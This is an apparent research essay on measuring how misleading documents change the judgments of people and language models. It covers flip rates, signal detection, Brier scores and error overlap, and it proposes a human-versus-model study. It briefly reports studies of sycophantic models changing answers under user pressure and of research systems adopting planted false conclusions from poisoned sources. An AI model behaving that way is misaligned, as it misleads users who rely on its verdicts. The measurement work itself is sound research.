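Language models can also leave out the cause of an answer when they explain it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. A model's explanation is also generated text, and it isn't guaranteed to describe the process that produced the verdict.

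A more reliable way to find the cause is to change the detail the model gave as its reason and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a model says that it ignored the post "Harwick's DVD loans fell in 2023" because DVDs aren't books. The researcher can change "DVD" to "book" and ask again. If the model still ignores the post, something else was enough to make it do so, such as distrust of the author or knowledge of the library's figures.

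The test is harder to run on people because someone who has read the first version will remember it. Researchers can give the two versions to different people, but then the comparison shows what influenced the group on average, not why any one person answered as they did.

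## Measures that separate knowledge, caution and susceptibility

A single accuracy score can't show whether misleading documents changed a reader's judgments. Three readers could each judge 60% of claims correctly after seeing such documents, but for different reasons. The first might know little about the subject and have scored 60% without the documents. The second might know more but call a claim false whenever there is any doubt, and so misjudge some true ones. The third, the only one the documents misled, might have scored 85% without them.

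### Flip rates

The most direct measure of being misled is the harmful flip rate. Only a correct answer can undergo a harmful flip, and only a wrong answer can undergo a helpful one, so each rate has its own denominator:

- harmful flip rate = harmful flips ÷ answers that were correct before the document
- helpful flip rate = helpful flips ÷ answers that were wrong before the document

In an invented test, Nora and Omar each judge 100 claims, first alone and then with a mixture of supporting and misleading documents.

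| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful flips | 3 | 24 |
| Helpful flips | 1 | 22 |
| Correct after reading | 58 | 58 |
| Harmful flip rate | 3/60 = 5% | 24/60 = 40% |
| Helpful flip rate | 1/40 = 2.5% | 22/40 = 55% |

Nora and Omar both lost two points overall, but Nora hardly reacted to the documents, while Omar changed 46 of his 100 answers. Omar may be gullible or sensibly responsive, depending on which documents changed his answers, so a study should report both rates separately for supporting and misleading documents.

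Subtracting one rate from the other doesn't give the net change, as *MemoReason* (2026) points out about a similar pair of rates. Omar's helpful rate is 15 points higher than his harmful rate, yet he lost accuracy. If *a* is the accuracy before reading, *h* the harmful flip rate and *g* the helpful flip rate, the accuracy afterwards is:

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

With both rates at 20%, a reader who starts at 60% accuracy drops to 56%, and one who starts at 90% drops to 74%. They are equally easy to sway, but the better-informed reader's accuracy falls further because that reader had more correct answers to lose.

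The same changes from correct to wrong answers can look universal or negligible, depending on the denominator. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined what happens when a newer search program replaces an older one. On 143 questions, one new program missed a relevant passage that the old one had found. With the old program, 24 of these questions had been answered correctly, and all 24 answers became wrong with the new one. Those 24 were 100% of the previously correct answers on these questions, 16.8% of the 143 questions, and 0.37% of the 6,484 questions for which the old program had found a relevant passage.

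When a test allows more than two verdicts, a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer. An early definition in *Are You Sure?* (2023) counted any change from a wrong answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) counts only changes to the right answer, which is better for a dataset with four verdicts, such as AVeriTeC.

Some answers would have changed without any document. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed closed models' answers about as often as asking the same question again. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long strings of nonsense words before test questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on one test stayed at 78% because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by about 20 points, even after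 the researchers subtracted an estimate of chance variation.

A flip rate therefore needs a control. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied how models respond when a user challenges their answer. They replayed each conversation with the challenge deleted and everything else unchanged, then subtracted the flips that still occurred. The same method works for documents. If 30% of correct answers flip after the model reads a misleading document and 8% flip when it is only asked again, the document accounts for about 22 percentage points.

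The error rate in the control condition can also be close to zero. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems that search for sources and write reports. None reached the planted false conclusion without a misleading document. They reached it 54.7% of the time on average with one such document and 58.3% with five.

Even a well-controlled flip rate measures the response to only one kind of pressure. Huang and Zhang tested ten recent models on moral questions and ranked them by how far they moved when a user stated a contrary opinion, and again by how far they moved when a user challenged them without offering an opinion. The two rankings were almost unrelated. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points after a fairly confident opinion and by less than five after a mild challenge. Huang and Zhang didn't treat the dataset's consensus answers as the truth, so these figures measure movement rather than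 error. Models also moved about 40 points more on questions they had initially answered inconsistently, so a test full of uncertain items will produce more flips.

An intervention that lowers the rate of harmful flips may just make a model less likely to change its answers in general. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), pruning, which removes parts of a model, reduced harmful flips in nearly every condition, but it also reduced helpful ones.

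### Discrimination and caution

Flip rates don't show whether a reader who answers "false" recognises false claims or says "false" to most things. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses *H*, the share of true claims that a reader calls true, and *F*, the share of false claims that the reader calls true:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that true claims seem more plausible than false ones on average, with some overlap, and that a reader answers "true" when a claim's plausibility passes a threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, *d*′ is the distance between the two groups, measured in units of their spread, and *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between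 them. A *d*′ of 0 means the reader is guessing, and a positive *c* means the reader is reluctant to call claims true.

The table below gives *d*′ and *c* for the American students and five models, calculated from their scores on MSVEC2's scientific claims. For GPT-4o, for example, *H* is 0.92 and *F* is 0.12, so *d*′ is 1.405 + 1.175 = 2.58 and *c* is −(1.405 − 1.175)/2, or about −0.12.

| Reader | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | Accuracy |
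|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.72 | 0.31 | 1.08 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 2.12 | −0.07 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 2.22 | −0.23 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.12 | 2.58 | −0.12 | 0.90 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 2.61 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 1.94 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o and GPT-o1 distinguish true claims from false ones about equally well, but GPT-o1 has a much higher threshold for calling a claim true, so its accuracy is nine points lower. If the theory's assumptions hold, both would score about 90% on an equal mix of true and false claims with a neutral threshold. GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same accuracy, although GPT-o1 appears to distinguish true from false claims better.

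GPT-o1's *d*′ is much less certain than it appears in the table. If 57 of the 123 test claims were false, the same proportion as in the whole dataset, accepting no false claims would give an infinite *d*′, accepting one would give 2.39, and accepting two would give 2.09. A common correction adds a half to each count and one to each total, which would change the infinite value to about 2.65. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also uses this correction. GPT-o1's caution is clearer, since *c* would still be about 0.77 if it had accepted two false claims.

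The published rate of 99% for rejecting false claims is odd. A rate that rounds to 99% requires at least 67 false claims, and MSVEC2 has only 64. Unless the figure averages several runs, it is another sign of a mistake in the paper's results.

The students' value has a different weakness, because Curtis and colleagues pooled all 23 students' answers as if one person had given them. Suppose two students each have a *d*′ of 2, but one is cautious, with a *c* of 1, and the other is trusting, with a *c* of −1. Their pooled *H* is 0.74 and their pooled *F* is 0.26, which gives a *d*′ of only 1.28. Differences in caution among the students could therefore account for part of the models' lead.

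The value of *c* also depends on both the model and its prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) made 14 comparisons intended to push models towards one answer. The threshold moved reliably in all 14, but *d*′ did so in only three. Changing the order of the answer options moved *c* by 0.78 on average, a large part of the gap in *c* between GPT-4o and GPT-o1. Tests with several prompts would be needed to show that GPT-o1 is a cautious model.

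Psychologists use the same method with people. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* applied it to 256,337 judgments by 11,561 participants. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that hurrying people lowered their accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%, and attributed the drop to poorer discrimination. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* adds a third reason for accepting false claims, a bias towards one's own side. Researchers can detect this bias by comparing *c* for claims that favour the reader's party with *c* for claims that favour the other party.

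Researchers can measure the effect of documents by calculating *d*′ and *c* with and without them. If *d*′ falls, the reader has become worse at telling true claims from false ones. If only *c* rises, the reader doubts all claims more. RAGuard may not allow this calculation for misleading posts, because only four of the 85 in the preview belong to false claims, far too few to estimate *F*.

When readers give ratings instead of verdicts, a similar measure is the chance that they rate a random true claim above a random false one. This chance depends only on the order of the ratings, whereas the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims also grows when a reader uses more of the scale. In the experiment with briefings on persuasion tactics, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's gap was 1.61 points after it learned the tactics and 2.06 when it was also reminded that persuasive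 claims can be true. Its chance of rating a true claim higher was about 82% without the reminder and 81% with it, so the reminder widened the gap without improving the order of the ratings.

### Stated confidence

A reader is well calibrated if claims they call 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. Checking this takes many answers, because even a perfectly calibrated reader who is 80% sure of each of 20 verdicts will usually get from 12 to 19 right.

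A reader can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which claims are true. If half the claims are true, saying "50%" every time is enough. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a claim is true and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and saying "50%" every time scores 0.25.

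Suppose two readers each give the right verdict on 80% of claims. One always states 80% confidence in the verdict, and the other always states 99%. Their scores are:

- 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99² ≈ 0.20

Their accuracy is identical, but the overconfident reader does worse because each mistake costs nearly a full point.

Stated probabilities can also reveal harm that flip rates miss. If a misleading post lowers a reader's belief in a true claim from 90% to 60%, the verdict is still "true", so it doesn't count as a flip, but the Brier score for that claim rises from 0.01 to 0.16.

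Some researchers infer a model's confidence from how consistently it repeats an answer. This method can fail badly when the mistake is systematic. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer on 12 science questions. Confidence measured this way still averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude on those questions, though the sample is small.

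### Scoring abstention

"Not enough evidence" can be a judgment about the evidence or a way to avoid guessing. In AVeriTeC, it is sometimes the correct answer. RAGuard counts every abstention as an error, which gives readers a reason to guess even when they have no idea.

One alternative is to give a correct verdict 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong verdict −*k*. A reader whose chance of being right is *p* gains *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 3, only above 75%. People and models must be told the penalty beforehand, or their scores will depend on their guess about it.

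*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) shows how much the penalty for wrong firm verdicts matters. Added rules changed 24 of a system's firm verdicts to "not enough information". Ten of these had been correct. Five had been wrong and became correct, because the evidence was insufficient. The other nine were wrong before and after. The system therefore had five fewer correct verdicts, but also 14 fewer wrong firm ones. If a correct verdict (including a correct "not enough information") earns one point, a needless "not enough information" earns nothing, and a wrong firm verdict loses *k* points, the rules change the total score by −5 + 14*k*. They add nine points when *k* is 1, and they raise the score whenever *k* is above about 0.36.

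The size of the penalty for wrong firm verdicts can also change which model ranks higher. In the fixed-evidence test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the smaller Qwen model got 186 of 300 claims right and gave about 51 wrong firm verdicts, while the larger one got 156 right and gave about 28. If each wrong firm verdict subtracts 1 point from the number right, the smaller model leads by about 135 to 128. If each subtracts 3 points, the larger model leads by about 72 to 33.

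If researchers can't agree on a penalty, they can report both the share of claims that received a firm verdict and the accuracy of those verdicts. Either figure alone is easy to inflate; for example, a reader who gives a firm verdict on only the easiest claim may be 100% accurate.

### Matching the spread of human answers

When a claim has several defensible verdicts, researchers need to measure how far a model's probabilities are from the shares of people who chose each verdict. A simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap.

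The seven human verdicts on *AmbiFC*'s skunk claim were 71% "refuted", 14% "supported" and 14% "neutral". A model that gives "refuted" 98% and the others 1% each is 0.27 away from this distribution, while one that gives 60%, 20% and 20% is 0.11 away. Both would be correct by majority vote, but the second better reflects that the claim is open to dispute.

Seven people are a small sample, however. If the wider population split 71–14–14, even a model that matched it perfectly would be about 0.16 away, on average, from seven people chosen at random. The human distribution may also reflect disagreement among people who each feel certain, whereas a model's probabilities describe the uncertainty of one system.

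With even fewer answers per item, researchers can group items by how many people answered correctly. *The Shared Word* (2026) did this for Dutch word puzzles with three human answers each. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people had solved, so a claim that is hard for people isn't necessarily hard for a current model.

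### Error overlap

Two readers can have the same accuracy and fail on different claims. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a way to measure whether readers fail on the same items, which they used to compare people with image-recognition networks. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between annotators, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

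*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of claims that both readers got right or both got wrong. Expected agreement is the share that chance would produce, given their accuracies. For a person who is right on 80% of claims and a model that is right on 60%, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If their observed agreement is 0.60, *κ* is (0.60 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), about 0.09, which is barely more agreement than chance would produce.

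Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks' mistakes overlapped with one another more than people's did. In two of their experiments, the overlap between networks and people was close to zero. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapted the measure for language models. This version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probabilities that models give each option. Both that paper and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) report that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

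Voting among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Ana and Cleo, the invented readers whose mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, also have a *κ* of 0.5 because they are equally accurate. Error overlap could also test whether RAGuard's selection of posts gave people an advantage over models. If other models' errors overlap with GPT-4's much more than people's errors do, on posts not selected for their effect on a model, then a test made from GPT-4's mistakes puts those models at a disadvantage.

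Such a comparison would need many posts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 95% interval for *κ* can still be 0.2 wide after 400 items. With 64 claims, the number in RAGuard's human study, the interval around a *κ* of 0.09 would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. Unequal accuracies also limit *κ*. Readers who score 80% and 60% must differ on at least a fifth of the claims, so their *κ* can't exceed 0.55.

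Agreement between people can also be low after correcting for chance. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025), two groups of people were each right about 95% of the time, but the *κ* between them was only 0.16. A low *κ* between people and a model is hard to interpret without the *κ* between people for comparison.

The table lists the measures with the question each one answers.

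| Measure | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the verdict right? | It mixes ignorance, caution and susceptibility, and depends on the share of true claims |
| Harmful flip rate | How often does a document turn a correct answer into a wrong one? | Some answers would have changed anyway, and a reader who ignores every document does well |
| Helpful flip rate | How often does a document correct a mistake? | A reader who believes every document does well when the documents are supporting |
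| *d*′ | How well does the reader tell true claims from false ones? | It is unstable when a rate is near 0 or 1, and pooling different readers can lower it |
| *c* | How reluctant is the reader to call a claim true? | The wording of the prompt can change it |
| Calibration | Does stated confidence match the rate of success? | A reader who knows nothing can be perfectly calibrated |
| Brier score | How close are the stated probabilities to the truth? | One number combines knowledge with calibration |
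| Score with a penalty for wrong verdicts | How useful are the verdicts when a mistake costs more than an abstention? | A different penalty can reverse the ranking |
| Distance between answer distributions | Does the model's uncertainty match the spread of human verdicts? | A few annotators give a rough picture, and most of them may be wrong |
| Error overlap (*κ*) | Do two readers fail on the same claims? | It is imprecise on short tests, and unequal accuracies limit it |

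## Designing a study of people and current models

Nobody appears to have run a study that avoids the main faults of the existing ones, so this section proposes one. Ordinary readers and several current models would judge claims from a pool of about 350, with the same documents and instructions. The main measure would be how often misleading documents turn correct verdicts into wrong ones.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) came close to this kind of pairing. In the experiment, 391 British participants rated their agreement with statements on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated each participant, using a prompt that included the same comments and the participant's real first rating. The models changed their ratings more often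 than people did, but usually by less.

Those models were imitating participants, and the statements were matters of opinion, so the results can't show whether people or models are easier to mislead. They do show that a small average difference can hide much larger errors for individuals. GPT-5 Mini's final ratings differed from people's by only 0.01 points on average on a five-point scale, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. The proposed study therefore compares people and models claim by claim, and records probabilities as well as verdicts to detect small changes of mind.

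### Claims and documents

The study uses only claims made after every model's training cutoff, so no model can repeat a memorised fact-check. Two professional fact-checkers independently verify each claim, and the researchers drop it if the two disagree. The fact-checkers and every reader are told who made each claim and when.

Annotators who know the verified facts label each document by its content, recording which verdict it favours at face value and why. Nobody tries the documents on a model first. The annotators shouldn't pick documents because they fool people either, since that would bias the test in the models' favour.

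Each claim has four pairs of documents, plus a control with no documents. The examples use the true claim that Harwick's public library lent more books in 2023 than in 2022.

| Set | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | The annual report and a news story quoting it | Whether readers correct their mistakes |
| Misleading | "Harwick has stopped reading" and a similar post | Whether readers keep a correct answer |
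| Unrelated | Two articles about the library's roof | Whether readers ignore what doesn't matter |
| Mixed | The annual report and "Harwick has stopped reading" | Whether readers prefer the better evidence |
| None | The claim again | How often answers change by themselves |

Half the readers of each claim see the opposite claim instead, in this case that the library lent fewer books in 2023. That claim is false, but the annual report still favours the correct verdict and the resident's post still favours the wrong one. True and false claims therefore come with the same documents, which avoids the imbalance in RAGuard's preview.

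Pohl and colleagues also reversed their statements for half of the participants. After reading the comments, Gemini 3 Flash lowered its support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when the statement favoured one, but by only 0.05 when it opposed one. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 points respectively. If the study had used only one version of the statement, the model would have looked more or less persuadable than people, depending on the version.

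A computer assigns the document sets at random. Each person judges 50 claims, ten with each set and ten with no documents, in two sessions of 25. Models can judge every claim with every set because each judgment starts in a fresh conversation.

New claims may give people an advantage over models without search, because people may have followed the news. A model may also know too little about a new claim to resist a misleading post, and giving up a guess is often reasonable. The mixed set helps with both problems because it contains the evidence needed for the correct verdict. A lack of prior knowledge is then a much weaker explanation for a wrong verdict.

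### The same test for people and models

Zeng and colleagues told their human readers that a document could be supporting, misleading or irrelevant, and that fewer than five were irrelevant, although eight were. They told the models only that the context was not always relevant or correct, but also gave them two worked examples. Whether these differences favored the people or the models is hard to say.

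In the proposed study, every participant gets the same instructions and two practice claims. Participants judge each claim "true", "false" or "not enough evidence", and give a probability from 0 to 100% that it is true. A change from a correct verdict to "not enough evidence" is counted separately, because withholding judgment is different from accepting a falsehood.

A random half of the people and a random half of the model runs also get a warning that some documents point to the wrong answer. This shows whether the warning affects people more than models, or the reverse.

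Neither people nor models can search in the main experiment. In a smaller experiment, both search the same saved collection of web pages, which contains no AI-written summaries. If people used an ordinary search engine, they might just read a model's answer at the top of the results.

Giving an answer before reading the documents may make people reluctant to change it. To measure this anchoring, the researchers randomly assign half of the participants to see the claim and documents together and answer only once. Suppose that, on claims with misleading documents, people who answer first end up right 60% of the time and the others 50%. Answering first would then have raised accuracy on these claims by ten percentage points. The researchers can't count how many people in the second group changed their minds, but because assignment is random, they can use the first group's initial accuracy to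 estimate what the second group's would have been.

Models take both versions too. In one, the model answers about the claim and then receives the documents in the next message. In the other, it receives the claim and documents together.

The models come from several developers and include at least one open model, which other researchers can rerun after the commercial ones have changed. Each model answers without being asked to play a role and repeats every task five times, with reasoning switched on and off where possible. It explains its verdict only after giving it, because an explanation written first would be a form of reasoning.

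People also rate how familiar they are with each topic before reading. On ten of the 50 claims, people and models mark the passages they relied on and give a one-sentence reason. The software records how long people take. People answer questions about their political leaning at the end, so that the questions don't prompt them to think as partisans.

### One cue at a time

A second experiment is designed to find the causes of any gap between people and models. It uses single documents, each in two versions that differ in one detail, and each person sees only one version of a given document.

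| Cue | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "Harwick's library loans are down on last year", undated | The same post, dated June 2021 |
| Source | "The library has lost its readers", unsigned | The same post, signed by a campaigner for closing the library |
| Opinion | "Harwick has stopped reading" | The same post under the heading "Opinion" |
| Quantity | "Book loans fell by 12% in 2023" | "DVD loans fell by 12% in 2023" |

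Unlike the others, the quantity test has a first version that is a false statement about the claim itself, which a reader with no other information could reasonably believe. A careful reader should react to that version and largely ignore the one about DVDs. Since the researchers have to invent some of these documents, they tell participants the correct facts afterwards.

The gap is the models' harmful flip rate minus people's. In the invented results below, the gap is 20 points when the date is hidden, and showing the date could change it in several ways.

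| Condition | People | Models | Gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date hidden | 20% | 40% | 20 points | Unclear |
| Date shown, result A | 18% | 22% | 4 points | Models lacked the date, while most people had worked it out or didn't need it |
| Date shown, result B | 8% | 38% | 30 points | Models had the date but failed to use it |
| Date shown, result C | 10% | 30% | 20 points | The date helps both, and something else causes the gap |

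In result A, the date accounts for 16 of the original 20 points. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a reader's explanation, because the rest of the document stays the same and the versions are assigned at random.

Flip rates can't fall below zero, however. If people flip on only 3% of claims when the date is hidden, showing the date can hardly help them, so the gap between people and models will shrink if it helps the models at all. The researchers should therefore avoid documents that almost nobody believes.

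Researchers also need to add and remove the same cues in supporting documents. A signature or an "Opinion" heading might make readers suspicious of everything, which would reduce both harmful and helpful flips. Changing one cue at a time will miss cues that matter only in combination, such as a date that helps only readers who know which organisation published the figures.

### Participants who use AI

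Some people who take online studies ask a chatbot for the answers. If a share *s* of the human judgments really come from a model that behaves like those in the study, the measured gap is:

(1 − *s*) × true gap

A true gap of ten points would appear as 9.9 points if 1% of judgments came from a chatbot, 9.2 if 8% did, and 1.6 if 84% did.

The best direct evidence suggests that participants seldom use AI to complete studies, at least on one platform. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their work on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The histories showed that participants used ChatGPT for 1.00% of 712,930 submissions, although 68.4% of them had done so at least once. The 5% of users who did so most often accounted for 64% of the assisted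 submissions.

That 1% may not apply to a fact-checking study. It leaves out other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the users also used more than once a month. Participants may be more tempted to get help with a question that has a definite answer than with one about attitudes, and they got help more often in longer and better-paid studies. Two short sessions with a modest bonus for accuracy would be a reasonable compromise between motivating people and tempting them to cheat.

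The choice of platform can matter far more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (four of 50) and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk as likely chatbot users. The Prolific sample was small, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot, but those uncertainties can't explain such a large difference.

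Software can also take a whole survey without a person. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for such agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. This is encouraging, but a Prolific researcher led the study, and a sample of 125 can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%.

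Several common checks for chatbot use would work poorly. Completion time doesn't reliably identify chatbot users, since the people Xu and Malkin flagged tended to take longer than the rest. Counting how often someone left the survey page produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users. Checks on written answers aren't enough, because Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for chatbot-assisted writing doesn't cover.

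The most useful signs of AI use in Xu and Malkin's survey were copying the survey's text, pasting in text from elsewhere, and people's own admissions. The proposed study records copying and pasting throughout, and typing patterns on the ten claims that require a written reason. These records distinguish typing from pasting without storing anything sensitive, as WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends. A few obscure questions that hardly anyone could answer from memory help to catch people who photograph the screen and ask a chatbot on their phone.

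Blocking copy and paste is risky. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were poor, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used a chatbot. It is better to ask people not to use AI, record what they do and pay them regardless.

The researchers fix the rules for excluding people before seeing any scores, and report the results with and without the exclusions. As a further check, a supervised group takes the test in a room without phones. If their results differ noticeably from the online group's, undetected AI use is one possible reason.

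### How many people and claims

Suppose that the true harmful flip rates are 20% in one group and 30% in the other. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent eligible judgments needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

A judgment is eligible only if the reader's first answer was correct. Judgments from one person aren't independent, because a trusting person tends to be trusting every time. If each person provides *m* eligible judgments, and any two judgments from the same person have a correlation of *r*, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many judgments as it would if they were all independent. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the study needs about 840 judgments from 42 people in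 each group.

If people are right on 70% of claims at first, each person would have to read about 29 misleading sets to provide twenty eligible judgments. Only one claim in five comes with a misleading set, so each person would have to judge about 145 claims. In the proposed study, each person reads only ten misleading sets and provides about seven eligible judgments.

| Eligible judgments per person | Correlation | Judgments per group | People per group |
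|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 290 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 840 | 42 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1,940 | 97 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 460 | 66 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 810 | 116 |

The correlation has a large effect and is hard to guess. Chew and colleagues' estimates from sentence-labelling data imply a correlation of about 0.02 for whether annotators departed from the consensus, but about 0.3 for whether they later rejected their own labels. Those figures come from only four annotators, so researchers should estimate the correlation in a pilot study before choosing the number of participants.

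Measuring anchoring takes slightly more people. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy on the misleading sets requires about 73 people in each group, assuming a correlation of 0.1. Pohl and colleagues got complete responses from 391 of the 430 people they recruited, and a study with two sessions will probably lose more. Recruiting about 90 people per group, or 180 in total, would leave some margin for dropouts.

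The experiment with cues needs a much larger sample because it measures a change in a gap, which combines four flip rates, each with its own sampling error. Detecting a ten-point change takes about 580 eligible judgments per rate, or roughly four times as many in total as detecting a ten-point gap. If each person provides seven eligible judgments with the cue and seven without, the experiment needs about 83 people per cue, or about 330 for all four cues. This assumes that differences between people largely cancel out, because everyone sees documents with and without the cue.

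### Why more runs can't replace more claims

Repeated runs of a model on the same claim are easy to collect but add limited information, because a model that misreads a post about Harwick will often misread it again. The factor used for people applies here too, with repeated runs on one claim taking the place of repeated judgments by one person. If the correlation between runs is 0.8, ten runs on each of 100 claims give 1,000 judgments but only as much information as 122 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of runs on those claims would give no more information than 125 independent judgments.

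Estimating how a model would do on other claims requires adding new claims, because repeated runs only measure its consistency on the claims already in the study. With five runs per claim, the study needs about 244 eligible claims per model to match the 290 independent judgments. The pool therefore has about 350 claims, which assumes that a model's first answers are right 70% of the time.

The analysis has to allow for variation in both readers and claims. In the data that Chew and colleagues used, a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus on a typical item about 18% of the time. They estimated that this rate would be 32% for an item one standard deviation harder, and 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more prone to error. The choice of item therefore made more difference than the choice of annotator, but the data came from only four annotators, which is too few to show much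 about how people vary.

A mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that handles repeated measurements, can include both. For the cue experiment it would be:

log-odds of a harmful flip = *a* + *b* × model + *c* × cue + *d* × model × cue + *u* + *v*

"Model" is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person, and "cue" is 1 when the cue is present. *u* describes how easily each reader flips, and *v* describes how easily each claim causes flips. The important term is *d*, which measures how much the cue changes the gap between people and models. A fuller version also allows for claims that are hard only for people or only for models.

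Leaving out *v* would make the result look too certain, because a few unusually confusing claims could create a gap that wouldn't appear with another set. The researchers should also report results for each language model separately, because half a dozen models with overlapping training data are a poor sample of language models in general.

### What each explanation predicts

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would disprove their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance. The same practice would help in a study of people and models, because almost any difference between the two can be explained after the results are known.

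| Explanation | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models reason less well about evidence | They make more harmful flips even with mixed sets and with every cue shown | The gap closes when they have the same information as people |
| People and models trust sources differently | Naming the source changes the gap, while the other cues do little | The gap is the same whoever wrote the text |
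| The prompt causes the gap | A warning, or moving the documents to another message, closes it without reducing helpful flips | The gap persists with every prompt |
| First answers protect people | The gap appears only when readers answer before seeing the documents | The gap is the same without a first answer |
| There is no general gap | The difference is close to zero, or its direction varies between models and kinds of document | Most models do worse than people across most kinds of document |

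More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, if switching on reasoning reduces harmful flips and preserves helpful ones, that supports the first explanation for the model without reasoning. The model with reasoning may have no gap left to explain.

Separating source trust from poor reasoning takes an extra test. Models that don't react to the campaigner's signature may be ignoring signatures, or they may treat a campaigner as being as reliable as an unknown author. Replacing the campaigner with the library's statistician would help tell these apart. Models that ignore signatures would still not react, while models that trust campaigners more than people do should give the statistician more weight.

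A statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no gap. With flip rates of about 25% and the equivalent of 290 independent judgments per group, the 95% interval around the difference extends about seven points either way. A measured difference of zero would rule out a ten-point gap but not a five-point one. Narrowing the interval to five points either way takes about 576 independent judgments per group, so the researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest gap that would matter.
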